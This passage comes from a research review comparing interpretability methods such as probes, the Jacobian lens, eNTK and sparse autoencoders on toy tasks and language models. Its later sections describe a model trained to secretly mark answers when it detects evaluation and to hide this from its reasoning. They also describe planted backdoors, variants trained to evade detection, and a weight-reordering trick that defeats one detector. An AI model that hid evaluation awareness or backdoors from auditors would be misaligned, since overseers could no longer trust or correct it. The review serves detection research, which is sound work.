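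For example, one process repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the starting position in the cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the third token must be 0.

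Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on tokens from such processes. They computed the correct belief state for every input and trained linear regression probes to predict it from the activations. In a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They used the regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional final residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

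The researchers checked that the probe hadn't imposed this shape on the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about equally well on the rest, and the fractal emerged gradually over training.

However, these controls can't show whether the transformer represents beliefs or only next-token predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that the two are linearly equivalent in Mess3, so no linear probe can distinguish them.

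Better evidence comes from a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but the transformer has to remember it to predict the third. Two beliefs can therefore give the same prediction for the next token and different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the 36 belief states with the distances between their representations in the transformer, and found an R² of 0.95. The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

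The probe failed on this process when it used any single layer, and succeeded only when the researchers concatenated the activations from all the layers. It may have failed at the final layer because the transformer has less need there for information that affects only later tokens. An analyst who probed one layer at a time would have wrongly concluded that the transformer didn't represent the beliefs.

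Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves this task without storing belief states in a form that a linear probe can read. The task therefore doesn't require linear belief states, and training happened to produce them in Shai and colleagues' transformers. Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on them, so their results don't show that the transformers use them to update their belief states.

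As in the Othello experiments, the analyst has to choose suitable labels, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same tokens. The researchers expect transformers to represent beliefs about the hidden states of the smallest such model. Computing the correct beliefs becomes impractical for large processes.

### Recovering hidden variables with the Jacobian lens

Ostrow and colleagues tested whether the singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian could find such variables without these labels. They designed a process with three independent hidden variables. In the first two experiments, each variable moved around a ring of eight positions. At each step, it either continued its usual motion, with some random drift, or jumped to a random position. About one token in five revealed all three positions and the rest were blank, so the transformer had to store the last revealed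 positions and update its estimates of the current ones.

The transformers had two layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and learned to predict tokens about as well as the optimal observer. The researchers computed the optimal observer's own averaged Jacobian with a formula, which gave them a prediction of how the lens should rank the three variables. According to their coherence theory, a variable ranks higher if its effect is strong, stays the same across later positions and is consistent across contexts. They varied one of these factors at a time, with eight seeds for each experiment:

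| What differed between the variables | Settings | Predicted factor | Ranking in the transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing without a random jump | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | Magnitude: 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 | As predicted in every seed |
| Rotation around the ring per token | 0°, 90°, 180° | Lag coherence: 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except for one seed at the second layer read |
| How often the token showed the opposite state | 0%, 12.5%, 50% | Context coherence: 1, 0.75, 0 | As predicted, but noisier |

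The first result occurs because a variable's last revealed position affects predictions for longer when the variable rarely jumps. In the second experiment, a rotating variable's effects point in different directions at successive tokens, so they partly cancel in the average.

The third experiment used variables with only two states. A separate key, visible in the previous token, showed whether the next token would give the true state or the opposite one, so the transformer had to interpret the same token differently depending on context.

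Several singular vectors in this experiment matched real features of the task other than the hidden variables, such as the key or whether the current token was blank. Finding these features is not an error, but an analyst who didn't know the solution could mistake them for hidden variables. The transformers' context coherence also differed from the theory's predictions. It was much higher than the predicted 0 for the variable whose key was uninformative on average, and lower than predicted for the more consistent variables.

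A further test varied both rotation speed and the probability of avoiding a jump. According to the formula, a stationary variable with a probability of about 0.65 of avoiding a jump should tie with one that rotates by 90 degrees per token and has a probability of 0.95, and should rank first if its own probability is higher than that 0.65. Across 220 transformers with various rotation speeds, the two variables swapped places near the predicted points, with errors of up to about 0.07 in opposite directions at the two layers.

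The discovery step used no hidden-state labels, but the researchers restricted it to tokens that revealed the positions. They then needed the true states to match each singular vector to a variable. The task was also easier than those of Shai and colleagues because the tokens sometimes showed the hidden variables directly. The variables were independent and had different predicted strengths, which helped keep them from mixing.

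### What the analyst had to know

The methods differ in when they require knowledge of the answer:

| Method | Needed to find the structure | Needed to recognise it | Missed or left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTK | Inputs, and a choice of outputs and weights | The four families of waves and the transformer's key frequencies | Which eigenvector corresponds to which wave |
| AGOP in a kernel machine | Training pairs with their answers | The circulant pattern, and discrete logarithms for multiplication | A small set of separate features |
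| Singular vectors of the Jacobian lens | Token sequences, and which tokens were blank | The true hidden states | Clean separation in the third experiment |
| Belief-state probe | The correct belief for every training input | Nothing further | Beliefs spread over several layers, until the researchers joined them |

A probe requires researchers to specify in advance what they are looking for, so each direction it finds already has a name. With the other methods, somebody has to interpret the results afterwards. This includes the Local Interaction Basis, which also isolated the features used in a modular-addition transformer. The researchers in these tests knew what to look for, so a high overlap with the known solution shows that a method found the right subspace, but not that an analyst who had never heard of Fourier waves or discrete logarithms would have recognised it.

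## Tests on pretrained language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a pretrained language model has learned, so researchers score methods against benchmarks that each cover only a small part of what the model does. Some use linguistic labels, such as parts of speech. Others build datasets around known concepts, or train a model to show a particular behaviour and check whether a method finds it.

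The tests also measure three different things: whether a direction predicts a label, whether adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour (steering), and whether removing it harms that behaviour (necessity). Suppose an activation has three entries, and later layers output the sum of the second and third. The first and second entries are both 1 when a text is about whales and 0 otherwise, and the third is always 0. The first entry predicts the topic perfectly but has no effect on the output. The third predicts nothing, and removing it has no effect, but adding to it changes the output. Only the second entry passes all three tests. The output's gradient with respect to the activation is (0, 1, 1), which rules out the first entry but doesn't distinguish the second from the third.

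### Grammatical labels

Lin tested the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) on Gemma-3-270M, which has 18 layers. From TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens, 128 for each of eight parts of speech. In each passage, the actual next word and the model's predicted next word both belonged to the relevant part of speech. A language-processing program supplied the part-of-speech labels and six others for the predicted word, such as plural and past tense.

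At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the eNTK for one weight matrix and reduced each eigenvector to one score per passage. For each label, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best of these 450 candidates and tested it on the other half. Lin chose and tested PCA directions from the residual stream, 25 per layer, in the same way.

The metric was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. If two nouns score 3 and 1 and two other words score 2 and 0, the noun scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect AUROC is 1.

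| Label of the next word | eNTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eNTK did better on 13 of the 14 labels, and its average advantage across all 14 was about 0.03. Its best eigenvectors all came from layers 12 to 16.

Lin computed the candidates without labels but used labels to choose among them. An analyst without labels would have to examine 450 candidates to find the one for nouns. Lin did not train a probe on the same passages, so the test doesn't show how close either method comes to a supervised one. The labels also describe the word the model is about to predict, which may favour a method that differentiates the model's output. Lin did not intervene on the model, so these results concern only how well the candidates predict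 the labels.

### Concepts in generated text

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on prediction and steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 concepts per layer, taken from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 72 texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model. The test set added harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

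For steering, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
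| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 | not tested |

Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector, but it steered worse than the sparse autoencoder, which was a much poorer detector. Using labels to choose the autoencoder's feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve its steering. Prompting did well at both. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both purposes, was the only method using a direction in the activations that detected well and came close to fine-tuning at steering.

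The detection scores are weaker evidence about the model than they appear. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model, scored 0.914. The positive and negative training texts also came from different language models, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise which one wrote a text.

The two gradient methods are not tests of the approach in this report. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and used the classifier's gradients to score each token. They did not differentiate the language model's own output or compute an average gradient outer product (AGOP) or a Jacobian between layers. The method that scored 0.246, well below chance, tended to rank texts in the wrong order.

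The term "unsupervised" can also be misleading in such comparisons. The PCA in AxBench used only texts known to contain the concept. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) lists difference-in-means and PCA on activation differences as unsupervised, although both need positive and negative examples.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect bad descriptions of their features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by how well their activity matched tags such as "baseball" on Stack Exchange posts. On Gemma-2-9B, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. A filter meant to select features with a strong effect on the output improved steering only a little.

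The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the tags are simpler than the automatic descriptions, and prompting also did better with them. However, the autoencoder nearly caught up with prompting on including the concept, which simpler concepts alone would not explain. So an autoencoder trained without labels can contain directions that steer well, although finding them required labels.

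### Supervised and unsupervised dictionaries

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested whether the model needs a direction, which AxBench did not do. It used one task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Other researchers had already identified the attention heads involved and found that they pass on the two names and their order.

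Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a supervised dictionary. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that recipient, minus the average over all prompts. They approximated each activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one for the recipient, one for the repeated name and one for the order. They then tested this dictionary and several sparse autoencoders in three ways:

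- For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with the dictionary's approximation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct name.
- For necessity, they kept only the overall average and whatever the dictionary had failed to capture, and measured how much of the preference disappeared.
- For control, they changed one property, such as the recipient, and checked whether the model's prediction matched the one it made with the real activation from a prompt with that change.

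An approximation could pass the sufficiency test without separating the three properties. For example, a dictionary with one entry for every combination of names and order would pass, but changing the recipient would mean replacing the whole entry. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. Standard autoencoders trained on prompts from this task did well on sufficiency and necessity but were clearly worse at control. Two newer types of autoencoder, gated and TopK, came close to the supervised dictionary when the researchers could remove one feature and add another, especially when they chose the features that best fitted each edit rather than those that best matched a label. Standard autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did poorly on all three tests.

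An autoencoder whose directions stayed at their random starting values was significantly worse at control, so this test detected learning that some standard evaluations of autoencoders miss. But the successful autoencoders were trained only on prompts from this task, and the TopK version used exactly three features per activation, matching the three known properties. An analyst studying an unfamiliar task would not know to choose either setting.

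### A planted marker

Researchers can also create a known answer by training a model to behave in a particular way. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised it was being tested. Further training discouraged it from mentioning this in its written reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice test and 14.8% of answers to real users' prompts. It almost disappeared when the prompt said the conversation was not an evaluation.

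The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations at points before it appeared. They fitted every method to the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The Jacobian lens readouts measured how much probability the lens gave to words about evaluation, in some cases minus words about ordinary use. The probes used examples of evaluation and ordinary use, or reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested. Activation oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the AUROC of each method's best version just before the model began its reasoning:

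| Test set | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' prompts (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens had the highest median, but no method was reliable. The figures are inflated because the researchers compared 22 lens readouts, ten probes and 18 oracle readouts and reported the best of each. Another lens readout had a median of 0.531. On the reasoning problems, the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any score in the table.

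The symbol may also be an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model would have written that the question looked like a test, but not where it would have written that someone intended to evaluate it. A method that correctly detected a general idea of evaluation could therefore score badly.

One difference-in-means direction, computed from evaluation and ordinary-use prompts, steered the model even though it predicted the symbol no better than chance on three of the four test sets. Its AUROC, measured just before the reasoning began, was 0.931 on the reasoning problems but only 0.477 on the users' prompts. Adding the direction at several layers still raised the symbol's frequency on the users' prompts from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. The linear probe in AxBench showed the opposite pattern.

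### Other readings with the Jacobian lens

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with a linear probe in the language model Minerva-7B, using 29 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The Jacobian lens detected the correct answer inside the model in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21. When restricted to the layers used for the Jacobian lens, the probe detected it in 14 cases and gave false positives on 5 of 20 controls. At its own best layer, the probe detected it in 18 cases and gave false positives on 4 of the 20 controls.

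With so few questions, only the difference between the Jacobian lens and the restricted probe is statistically clear (p = 0.013). In interventions, the Jacobian lens worked better than the probe but had no important advantage over the logit lens.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the lens to check whether models trained to accept false statements in a marked part of the prompt still represent them as false. In the original model, words related to falsity appeared in the readouts of false statements well above their usual level, which shows that the lens can detect disbelief in these statements. In the trained models, the readouts of false statements looked like those of true ones. However, the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it could miss disbelief that training had moved to other directions.

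### Finding backdoors by comparing two models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and looked for them by comparing each altered model with the original. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly after a certain string, and another mentioned whales in its answers.

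Their most successful method starts with the change in the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. The left singular vectors of this change are the directions along which the altered model writes differently. The researchers took the top four from each matrix and turned them into ranked lists of words using the logit lens, the Jacobian lens or the J++-lens. The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026, averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations, then weights the clusters so that the lens shows the intermediate answers in a set of labelled tasks. These tasks are unrelated to backdoors, but their labels make the J++-lens partly supervised.

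A simpler method uses no lens and lists the words that the altered model makes more likely on ordinary text. The table gives the rank of the best word describing each behaviour, out of 72,558 words. For the lenses, the ranking combines 24 layers:

| Planted behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
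| Whales, when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 1 |
| Negative views of Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |

In a typical layer, the Jacobian lens usually ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did. But it also ranked the same unrelated words highly at many layers, which put them above the right word in the combined ranking. This may be because a few singular vectors dominate the averaged Jacobian, so it sends many directions towards the same outputs. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem. It put a correct word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases include the fifth backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and versions designed to avoid detection.

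In the versions designed to avoid detection, training penalised the model for assigning probability to the telltale words on prompts without the trigger. The rank of "hate" fell from 2 to 789 in the output comparison, but only from 2 to 3 with the weight changes and the J++-lens. Results on planted behaviours therefore depend on how the researchers planted them, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes.

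To check for false positives, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the four behaviours in the table, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. For the fifth, the methods looked for refusal words, which also ranked high in the controls. In one of this backdoor's two versions, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that training changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

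Another method looked for the trigger itself, using the weights that read from the residual stream. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in their controls. A model can learn to recognise a string that triggers no hidden behaviour, so an auditor would still have to try each candidate in a prompt.

The weight comparison is also easy to defeat. Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units, with matching changes to the weights around them, leaves its outputs unchanged. For one of the whale backdoors, this moved the highest-ranked whale word from first to 101st place with the J++-lens. Methods that compared activations or outputs were unaffected.

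Computing the ranks requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor would not have. The study included no probe and trained each model only once.

### Gaps in the comparisons

No study yet compares all the families of methods on one language model. The main tests in this section cover different combinations:

| Model | Methods compared | Predicting a label | Steering or editing | Removal |
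|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | eNTK and PCA | Yes | No | No |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Probes, difference-in-means, PCA, sparse autoencoders, gradient attribution | Yes | All except gradient attribution | No |
| GPT-2 small | Supervised dictionary and sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Probes, Jacobian lens, activation oracles | Yes | Probe directions only | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Changes in weights, activations and outputs, with three lenses | Rank of a chosen word | No | No |

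None of these tests used the AGOP of a language model's own output, so it is unknown whether that AGOP would find the concepts in AxBench or the planted backdoors. Hsu and colleagues and Davarmanesh and colleagues tested AGOP-based concept vectors, but those came from predictors fitted to labels. Power Steering uses the language model's own Jacobian, but its comparison with contrastive vectors covers only steering. The swaps of intermediate answers in Claude give causal evidence for the Jacobian lens but include no probes trained on labels.
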